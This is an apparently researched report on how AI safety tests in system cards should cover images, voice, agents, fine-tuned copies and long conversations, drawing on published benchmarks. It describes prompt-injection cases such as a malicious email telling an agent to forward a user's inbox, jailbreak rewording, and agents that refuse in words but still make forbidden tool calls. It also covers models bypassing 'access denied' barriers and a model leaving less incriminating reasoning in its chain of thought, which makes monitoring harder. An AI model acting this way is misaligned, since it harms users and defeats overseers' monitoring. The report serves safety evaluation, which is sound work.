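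Even an irrelevant picture can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of them in text alone and 88% to 99% with any image attached, including a blank one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often with a harmful image (76.9%) than in text alone (90.7%). *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a good design for separating these effects. Its researchers sent each request as text alone, with a blank image, with one fixed photograph, with one of twenty everyday photographs, and with a long stretch of neutral text instead of an image. The blank image shows whether having any attachment matters, and the neutral text helps rule out input length as the cause. They used 1,319 harmless requests as well as 655 harmful ones, so they could also detect a model that had started refusing everything.

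Moving part of a prompt's information into a picture usually makes models' responses less safe. *CSR-Bench* (2026) compared image-and-text prompts with text-only versions of the same information. Safety scores were lower with the image-and-text prompts for 11 of 12 open-weight model versions, by as much as 13.8 points.

Image output needs its own tests, because a model that would refuse to write something may still draw it. In *UniSAFE* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded about 33% of the time on tasks that produced images and 8% on tasks that produced text. The tasks were different, so this isn't a matched comparison, but the gap is large.

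OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with its safeguards in place and published the results at each stage. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) violated its policies and the safeguards missed 27, so 99.1% of the outputs were safe. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) violated the policies and the safeguards missed 58, so 99.2% were safe. The final figures are almost identical, but the safeguards missed 3.9% of the violating images in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. If thinking mode produced violating images as often as standard mode does, that higher miss rate would let many more of them through. Readers can calculate the miss rates only because OpenAI published the intermediate results.

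OpenAI also tried to get the image model to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of them accurate enough to be potentially useful, and OpenAI responded by treating the model as highly capable in biology and writing an image-specific policy. For the later ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a safeguard that analyzes the input image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits, which is the right approach when neither is harmful alone.

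### What a voice or image entry must state

A voice entry in a system card should state:

- whether the model received live speech, recordings, synthetic speech or transcripts
- how many speakers there were, with their ages, accents and languages
- whether the test included noise, interruptions and long conversations
- how many prompts the developer used, how it chose them and how many the model misunderstood
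- whether graders judged the audio or only a transcript
- which safeguards were on, and which other models could do part of the work
- results for children's voices, speaker identification and voice imitation, or a statement that there are none

An image entry should state whether the test covered input, output or both. For input, it should state whether the harm was in the words, the picture or only the combination, and give the score for the same requests made in text alone. For output, it should give the rate of violating images before and after safeguards were applied.

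Reporting voice tests doesn't take much space. An entry for an imaginary voice product might read: "We played 600 recordings of 40 adults, in English and Spanish, to the voice model with safeguards off. It misunderstood 30 requests and gave disallowed answers to 12 of the other 570 (2.1%). We graded only transcripts of its replies, so this test does not cover voice imitation. We have not tested children's voices."

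## Testing tools, browsers and computer use separately from chat

A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write an email persuading a pensioner to reveal her bank details still has to send it. An agent with an email account can send the email itself, then write to 500 more pensioners, without anyone having to read the messages first.

Tools also expose the model to prompt injection, which rarely arises in plain chat because the model mostly reads what the user types. Asking an agent to summarize an inbox is a harmless request, but one malicious email in it might contain instructions to forward all the others to an attacker.

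These risks need different tests. A refusal test checks whether the agent declines a malicious user's task, while an injection test checks whether it finishes an innocent user's task and ignores an attacker's instructions. Chat results are weak evidence that an agent will refuse harmful tasks and almost no evidence that it will resist injection.

### Harmful requests in chat and in a browser

In 2024 researchers began comparing how models handle similar harmful requests in chat and as agents. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful browser tasks and paired each with a chat request. They also built 40 imitation websites, so that an agent could, for example, post on a fake Twitter without harming anyone. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% of the tasks as a browser agent. After people reworded the tasks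 it had refused, the agent attempted 98%. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus attempted far fewer, 11% at first and 40% after rewording.

The researchers tried to find which part of the agent caused the drop. Giving the models stand-in tools, such as one for sending email, made little difference. Adding about 25,000 tokens of web page to the chat requests made Gemini 1.5 less safe but had little effect on the other models. The large drop appeared only in the complete browser agent, so repeating chat tests on a model with a few tools attached does not test the browser product.

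*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap. Its 110 malicious tasks use imitation tools and take several steps, such as finding a forger on the dark web and then emailing an order for a fake passport. The researchers rewrote some of the tasks as requests that needed only a chat answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these in chat and 50.0% as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. The gap was wider when the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused more often as an agent than in chat, so chat results don't always make a model look safer.

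An agent can also look safe because it lacks the ability to complete harmful tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 1% of the AgentHarm tasks but scored only 62.2% for completing them. It scored 67.7% on harmless versions of the same tasks, which suggests that its score on the harmful tasks was limited more by ability than by safety training. Kumar and colleagues dropped one agent framework from their study because it couldn't complete ten harmless tasks. Any refusal test for an agent needs to check performance on harmless tasks, just as a voice test needs a count of misheard requests.

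Later work found similar gaps on other surfaces. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them outside the agent. It also describes a study where putting models inside coding agents made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often on average. Agents can also behave differently across the surfaces that "computer use" covers. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), agents limited to a graphical interface (windows, buttons and menus) were less capable and less permissive than agents without that limit.

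### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Some of the browser agents that Kumar and colleagues tested apologized, wrote that they couldn't help, and then clicked the search button. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent that submitted spam and then said it could not help with submitting spam. A grader who read only the final message would have counted it as a refusal.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models refuse a request in text but still make a forbidden tool call. They gave six models imitation tools for work in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and checked every tool call against fixed rules. The worst result was for GPT-5.2 with a system prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it also made a forbidden tool call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

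The 79% figure probably overstates the harm. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, and a case qualified only if the final reply contained no private data. A model that opened a patient's record and then declined to share it would therefore count as a failure. Opening the record is bad, but much less bad than emailing it to someone. It is more worrying that, with an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 both made a forbidden call and put private data in its reply in 46% of runs, compared with 11% for Claude.

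Cartagena and Teixeira also found that Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with the ordinary prompt, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, and among runs with at least one tool call, all six models had similarly poor results. They conclude that Claude's advantage was mainly tool avoidance. But a model that properly refuses a malicious task will usually call no tools, so excluding runs without tool calls removes many of the correct refusals. Testers have to check whether the agent still uses tools on harmless tasks to tell caution from a general reluctance to use them.

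Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made this comparison for five open-weight models. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but it rarely called tools in general. It called one on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so some of its apparent safety came from calling fewer tools overall. When it did call a tool on a harmful request, the call was always unsafe.

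Their main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. This share ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, and about 150 of those 289 led to unsafe calls. The measure is good for deciding whether to carry over a chat result, because a model can't improve its score by refusing less in chat. But the prompts in the tool version also named the tools to use, so the measure doesn't isolate the effect of having tools.

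Looking for a cause, the researchers found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether training models to refuse in text would also reduce harmful tool calls. The training sometimes did, but two of the models stopped calling tools for harmless requests too.

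### Claude Opus 5's refusal tests

Most of the models in these studies are old or small, so a developer's tests of its own recent model are more useful for judging current products. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) includes separate refusal tests for Claude Code and for computer use.

In the Claude Code test, Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or spying software, 10 times each. Opus 5 refused in 89.00% of the 610 runs. The computer-use test had 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse, and Opus 5 refused 105 of them (93.75%). Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards that products may have.

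| Model | Claude Code: malicious requests refused | Claude Code: permitted requests completed | Computer use: malicious tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

The two tests involved requests for different kinds of harm, so the figures for Opus 5 don't show that it is safer operating a computer than writing code. Comparing models is more informative. Sonnet 5 refused the most in Claude Code but was nine points behind Opus 5 in computer use, so a reader who chose a model by its coding refusals could easily choose the wrong one for computer use.

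Sonnet 5's caution also led it to complete noticeably fewer of the 61 permitted requests Anthropic ran, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities (middle column). Anthropic doesn't report results on permitted tasks for computer use. Opus 5's refusal rate on malicious computer-use tasks was 12 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, but readers can't tell whether it also began refusing legitimate ones.

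Repeated attempts matter for refusals too. Anthropic doesn't break down the roughly 67 failures by prompt. If every malicious prompt had an 11% chance of succeeding, someone who tried the same prompt 10 times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead seven prompts nearly always worked and the other 54 never did, retrying would achieve little, but the seven would need urgent attention.

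Opus 5's chat results look better. It declined all 300 prohibited election-related requests in a single-turn test. The subjects differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of tools, but the chat result would be a poor guide to the 89% in Claude Code. Chat and tool-use results can also change separately from one model to the next. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than recent Claude models did, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks at comparable rates.

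Some agent tests use malicious tasks to measure ability rather than refusal. To test how well Opus 5 could run influence campaigns on social media, Anthropic ran simulations with a version that had reduced harmlessness training. That version scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. The version that customers use refused the tasks.

### Prompt injection on three surfaces

The same card has the clearest published example of why injection results need a separate entry for each surface. The figures below are for Claude Mythos 5 with thinking on.

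| | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Scenarios broken, no safeguards | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Attacker | Automated tool, trained against earlier models | Automated tool, trained on these scenarios | Professional red teamers |
| Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | 0.41% | 0.46% | 0% |
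| Scenarios broken, with safeguards | 11 of 40 | 3 of 14 | 0 of 129 |

Fewer than one in 200 coding attacks worked against Mythos 5, while 7.03% worked against Opus 4.8, about 16 times the rate. In the browser the two models were almost level, at 29.7% and 31.5%. Someone who saw only the coding column might reasonably decide that Mythos 5 was safe to use in a browser, and would think it far more robust than Opus 4.8.

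Anthropic's tests differed in several ways besides the surface, so the results don't show that browsers are 66 times as dangerous as coding. The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade's coding techniques had been developed on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so some may have been out of date. The browser attacks came from professionals, and Anthropic chose environments with high-quality attacks that the agent was certain to see. In ordinary use, a browser agent would visit many pages with no attack, and might scroll past some of the attacks on other pages.

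The coding and browser tests also allowed different numbers of attempts, and correcting for that widens the gap in the share of scenarios broken. About 36 of the 8,000 coding attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, spread over 8 scenarios, an average of 4.5 successes per 200 attempts in each. At that rate, an attacker who stopped after 10 attempts per scenario would probably have broken only one or two of the 40 scenarios. The browser attackers had 10 attempts per scenario and broke 71 of 129.

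Comparing models within the browser test avoids some of these problems, because each model faced the same scenarios and number of attempts. Only 0.93% of the browser attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5. In the coding test, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 had been about equally robust, with attack success rates of 0.31% and 0.45%. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 had a particular weakness in the browser that didn't show up in the coding test. However, Anthropic doesn't state which models the red teamers practiced on. If they developed their attacks against Mythos 5, its rate would be unfairly high.

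A proper test of the surface would hold everything else constant. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for ability, but not safety, in *GUI vs. CLI*. They gave agents 440 desktop tasks with identical goals, starting states and checks, to complete either through the screen or through typed commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command agent 48.2%. After the researchers added missing commands, the best command result rose to 69.3%, so much of the original difference had come from the tools supplied. An injection test could copy this design by putting the same malicious instruction in a document that one agent opens as a file and another opens in a browser, and giving the same attacker an equal number of attempts on each.

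The final row of the table shows results for auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards in the browser test, which checks incoming material for injections and blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but a true failure rate of around 2% of scenarios could still produce that result by luck. Claude Cowork, the product whose harness Anthropic used, always checks incoming material but doesn't always run in auto mode. The card has no figure for Cowork without auto mode, a configuration between the two that Anthropic tested. For coding and computer use, the safeguards were only the checks on incoming material, so the safeguard results aren't comparable across surfaces either.

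A summary can easily leave all this out. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It also applied its findings on agent safety "by extension" to Fable 5, the version for general use. Fable users would also have wanted to know about the 29.7% browser rate, even though it was measured without safeguards. The injection tables in the Opus 5 card have no row for Fable 5, so its users have to rely on a result carried over from Mythos.

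### The public injection competition

These results come from Anthropic, which was still setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides outside evidence from a public competition, although its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user.

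No model resisted every attack. The overall success rate was 4.82% for agents that called tools, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. These differences are much smaller than the ones in the Opus 5 card, but some individual models had large differences. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool calling. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. Three of the models can't process images and weren't in the computer-use tests, so the three averages don't cover the same models.

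The competition also suggests that attackers need different methods for different surfaces. When the researchers ranked the most successful strategies for tool calling, coding and computer use, the top-three lists had only one strategy in common. A developer that reuses its best coding attacks in a browser may therefore get a reassuring result only because those attacks suit coding better than browsing. But some attacks are more general. One template for telling agents they were in a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

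The attack success rate depends heavily on what is counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The researchers included these private trials in the total and got a rate of about 3.2% (8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts). Counting only the 67,634 submissions raises the rate to 12.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

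Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less. But the participants varied in skill, and a few contributed a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information would probably do better than the average participant, so the rates are not an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could do.

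Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a benchmark from a later round of this work. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so readers could not have calculated the 20.0% from the 3.1%. Mythos 5 also did well, at 2.6% within 15 attempts, but the benchmark combines coding, computer use and tool use, and readers could not have predicted the poor browser result from a good combined score.

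### What an agent entry must state

For each agent surface, a system card should state:

- **Tools:** what the agent could use during the test, and whether the tools were real or imitations.
- **Permissions:** which accounts, files and networks it could reach, and which actions needed a person's approval.
- **Harness:** the product or test software that ran the agent, with its version and any safeguards.
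- **Attempts allowed:** how many times an attacker could try each scenario, whether they could revise the attack, and which models they had practiced on.
- **Unit of counting:** whether a percentage refers to attempts, submissions or scenarios, and whether an attempted action counts as a success or only a completed one.

Refusal results also need the number of prompts and runs, the completion rate on similar harmless tasks, and confirmation that the grader checked the agent's actions as well as its text.

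OpenAI's landing page for the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, is a good model for disclosing an agent's tools and the risks they add. It lists a remote visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside applications such as Google Drive. It also identifies terminal access as a new risk that led OpenAI to add safeguards. Readers can see from this that a chat test would cover very little of what the agent can do.

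Anthropic's browser test meets much of the list. Anthropic names Claude Cowork as the harness, gives the number of attempts, and reports both attempts and scenarios. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account. The main omission is the agent's permissions. Anthropic doesn't state whether the agent was logged in to email or a bank, or whether it had to ask before sending or buying anything, so readers know how often an attacker could take control of the browser but can't tell how much damage the attacker could have done.

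## Testing fine-tuned models and long conversations

A hotel chain might take a model its developer has tested thoroughly, train it further on 5,000 old replies to guests, and put the result on its website. A guest might then talk to it for three hours, although the developer's longest test conversation lasted ten minutes. The extra training changes the model, and the long conversation gives it far more text to respond to than it had in the tests. Either can make the published results a poor description of how the model behaves with the guest.

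### How fine-tuning changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Fine-tuning continues the training with a customer's own examples. Google Cloud says its service adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the answers in the customer's data. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. Google Cloud describes the output of a tuning job as a new model that combines the newly learned weights with the original model.

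The hotel's copy therefore calculates its answers differently from the model in the system card. Its refusals also depend on the weights, and the hotel's examples contain no harmful requests, so this training doesn't reward the copy for refusing them. The copy may well still refuse nearly all of them. But if the developer measured a 98% refusal rate on the original model, that figure is a carried-over result for the copy, and someone has to give a reason to believe it still holds.

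### What researchers have measured

The best-known evidence that safety test results may not hold after fine-tuning is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues released in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Harmful training data badly weakened the model's protections, but common, harmless datasets also weakened them "to some extent", according to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). A customer could therefore make a model less safe without meaning to.

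The effect has also turned up in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that anyone can download, became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, although the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved much more of the models' safety, and they remained competitive at mathematics. The loss therefore depends partly on how a service trains its copies, which the developer can usually control and the customer usually can't.

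Fine-tuning can also make safety harder to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning lowers safety and makes test results less consistent, so one run of one test is weak evidence about a fine-tuned model's safety.

The choice of measure also matters. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on Llama models trained on general instructions and tested after each pass through the data. One automatic grader judged whether the replies were harmful, and another judged whether the model had complied or refused. The models complied more often than they produced harmful content, because some of their answers were safe without being refusals.

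Suppose the original model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and a fine-tuned copy refuses 70. If 20 of the copy's 25 extra answers are harmless, the refusal rate has fallen by 25 points but the rate of harmful answers has risen by only 5. A report that gives only refusal rates makes the copy look much less safe than it is. As with agents, the report also needs to include scores on harmless tasks, because a copy that fine-tuning has made incoherent can look safe.

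These recent experiments used small open models, so they don't show how much safety a fine-tuned copy of a large commercial model loses. They are still a good reason to test such copies.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is January 14, 2027.

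An inventory should list old fine-tuned copies of a model even after the developer stops making new ones. The old copies are likely to miss later safety improvements, because a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 doesn't get the safety training of GPT-6.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google lets customers tune some Gemini models with text, images, audio and video, and AWS lists models from its own Nova family as tunable, including Nova 2 Lite and the image generator Nova Canvas. A fine-tuned image generator needs the image output tests as well as the text ones.

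### Testing copies that don't exist yet

A developer can't test every future fine-tuned copy of its model before launch, because it doesn't have the customers' data, but it can make some copies of its own. For example, it could train 20 copies on ordinary datasets such as customer service replies, legal summaries and mathematics problems, then run the same safety tests on the original and all the copies. The mathematics problems are worth including because earlier research, reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that the format of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses, and mathematical formats were among those that reduced safety most.

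The average over the fine-tuned copies could hide a serious problem. If 19 copies refuse 97% of harmful requests and one refuses 40%, the average is still about 94%, so the developer should publish the worst result too. Even if about 14% of similar copies were unsafe, all 20 could pass without that being very surprising. That estimate may not hold for a customer who fine-tunes on a kind of data the developer never thought of.

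Screening customers' training data is the cheapest protection and makes sense for catching openly harmful examples, but it does little to prevent accidental damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) explains that harmless examples that weaken a model can pass a toxicity filter because they contain nothing toxic. For example, a hotel's polite replies about towels would pass any sensible filter.

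The best evidence comes from testing the model after fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that tests fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, first screens the training data. After training, it simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and checks the replies for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If too many replies are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model and receives a message naming the categories the model failed.

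This directly tests the model that the hotel's guests would use, and customers can't change the thresholds. Its main weakness is that the four categories don't cover cyberattacks, leaks of private data or prompt injection, so passing is no evidence about those. Microsoft's page also doesn't give the acceptable rate of harmful replies. The service keeps only the final verdict on whether a model can be deployed, but Microsoft could still use those verdicts to publish the share of fine-tuned copies that fail. That figure would be more informative than most of the experiments on small models.

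Microsoft explains this in product documentation, where readers of a model's system card may not find it. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has no section on fine-tuned copies. That may be reasonable if customers can't fine-tune the model, but Anthropic could state in one sentence whether they can.

### Documents, conversations and agent runs

"Long context" can refer to different situations. A lawyer might paste in 500 pages of contracts and ask a single question. Someone who can't sleep might exchange 300 messages with a chat app. A coding agent might work for six hours, reading files and error messages. All three could give the model 200,000 tokens, but they carry different risks.

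The lawyer gives the model nearly all the text at once, and other people wrote it, so the main dangers are that the model overlooks something or follows an instruction hidden deep in the text. In the conversation, the user can push a little further with each message, and the model's earlier concessions remain in its context. The coding agent mostly reads the results of its tools and its own previous actions, and an early mistake can lead to a long series of bad decisions. Testing the model with long documents therefore covers little of what can go wrong in the conversation or the coding task.

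### OpenAI's August 2025 statement

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. The company published it after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

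This disclosure was useful because it showed readers that good results from short tests might not apply to the conversations where people were most vulnerable. But OpenAI didn't give a failure rate or define "long", so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trouble began after 20 messages or 500. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) later estimated over 95% reliability in longer conversations, but didn't say how long those were either.

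OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported more progress, with safe responses in long single conversations improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to use without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 40% to 90% if it is measured in percentage points.

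The same post describes a new feature that lets ChatGPT keep short notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later chats. If a user describes wanting to hurt someone on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question on Wednesday, the model may have the context to connect the two. A test that starts every conversation without notes from earlier chats can't measure this. OpenAI tested the feature separately on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and reported improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

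### How safety changes from turn to turn

Researchers outside the company have published safety rates by conversation length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested open models in conversations with a simulated user who often made unsafe requests. Nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe 11 steps into the conversation. Gemma 4 26B had the lowest rate, at 15%.

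As the conversations went on, the simulated user's messages generally became safer, yet the models' replies kept getting worse. If the models had been reacting only to the latest message, their replies should have improved, so the conversation history probably matters. One plausible reason is that earlier unsafe requests and replies stay in the context, though the researchers don't call this the only cause.

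Safety can fall within the first few turns of a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user says they intend to treat their own medical condition. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Among the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one.

First replies were also an unreliable way to compare models. One model gave unsafe guidance in fewer of its first replies (25.8%) than GPT-5.4 Mini (33.8%). But when a conversation began safely, it later gave unsafe guidance 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

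The results don't isolate the effect of length, because the second question was different from the first. The unsafe rate for second replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of follow-up, even when the first reply had been safe. Developers need two further tests. One would ask the same question at turns 1, 30 and 300, with harmless conversation in between, to show whether length itself makes replies less safe. The other would let the user react to each answer, which is closer to what happens when someone keeps pressing for an unsafe answer.

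The TAF-MED results also show how much the choice of what to count can matter. All four of these figures describe the same conversations:

| What the percentage counts | Unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| First replies | 26.4% |
| Final replies | 53.1% |
| All replies | 47.5% |
| Conversations with at least one unsafe reply | 71.6% |

A developer could truthfully put any of them at the top of a report. The last is usually the most relevant to a person relying on medical advice, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

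### A decline that the fixed test missed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models it introduced in ChatGPT that August, illustrates why conversations need their own test. OpenAI's usual test grades the model's final reply in a fixed conversation. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934, almost the same as its predecessor's 0.937. OpenAI also ran simulated conversations in which an adversarial user reacted to the model's answers. In these conversations, the share of safe replies on self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so unsafe replies became three times as common.

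OpenAI disclosed that the fall was statistically significant. It also said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments with the new model, and that it would keep monitoring after launch. The online result is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI describes such conversations as uncommon, so an experiment would need very many users to detect a change in them. The card doesn't give the experiment's size. The simulated test deserves considerable weight until OpenAI can explain why the two results differ.

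The 0.901 is calculated per message, so it's hard to know how many conversations went wrong. If each conversation had ten replies, an unsafe rate of about one reply in ten could mean a single unsafe reply in almost every conversation, or one conversation in ten where every reply was unsafe. The section also doesn't include the number of turns in the simulations. If later replies are worse, as they were in the outside studies of open models, a developer could raise its score just by ending the conversations sooner.

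OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-6 Astra in September, and reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The OpenAI card also describes conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may be dangerous, but the whole exchange does. This is a good design because it tests whether the model can combine information from separate messages, but the card's descriptions of these tests don't give their length.

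### Long inputs to agents

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to harmful tasks padded with large amounts of other text. They added up to 200,000 tokens before or after the instructions in tasks from AgentHarm. The padding was random tokens, fiction, relevant Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

As the random padding after the task grew longer, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. The extra refusals may therefore not show an improvement in safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of them.

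Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The size of the drop is unclear because the abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section gives half the original rate, or about 40%. At that length the agent could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals didn't mean it completed more harmful ones. The worry is that a later model could keep its abilities at 200,000 tokens and still lose its refusals. GPT-5 refused at a high rate at every length tested.

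GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost their abilities faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Two tests with "200,000 tokens of context" can therefore give quite different results, so a developer should state where in the context the task appeared.

### Long agent runs

The padding experiment is closer to the lawyer's 500 pages than to the coding agent's six hours, because the researchers supplied the extra text and the agent didn't build it up by working. OpenAI discusses real long runs in a post on long-horizon models and describes pausing the internal deployment of a new model after incidents. The company recommends that an evaluation match the "horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", so if agents run for six hours in practice, some tests should too. It also recommends judging a sequence of actions by the outcome it is heading toward, since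 each step can be acceptable by itself.

Developers can make test runs realistic by using real tasks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI regards this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers have different tasks.

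OpenAI identified the misbehavior by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. But OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's misbehavior was harder to detect. Astra also did better in tests that graders could score by its actions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

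Starting the agent partway through a job takes less computation than running the whole job. In one test, OpenAI placed its models in a work environment just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and checked whether they tried to get around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Developers could use this method to study the sixth hour of a run without repeating the first five each time, provided they gave the agent a realistic history, since a short invented one would not test the effect of a long run.

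### A large context window is not a safety result

Anthropic advertises a 1-million-token window for Claude Fable 5.2. If a typical question and answer total 500 tokens, filling that window would require 2,000 exchanges, and an 11-exchange safety test would use about 0.5% of it. Few people will ever have a conversation of 2,000 exchanges, so a developer doesn't need to focus its tests on conversations that long, but it should state how long its test conversations were.

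Published capability tests give much more detail about length. OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark tests whether a model can find particular items in a very long text. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million. But OpenAI's card describes Astra's simulated mental health conversations only as "extended", so readers can't tell whether OpenAI tested its handling of a distressed user for 10 messages or 1,000.

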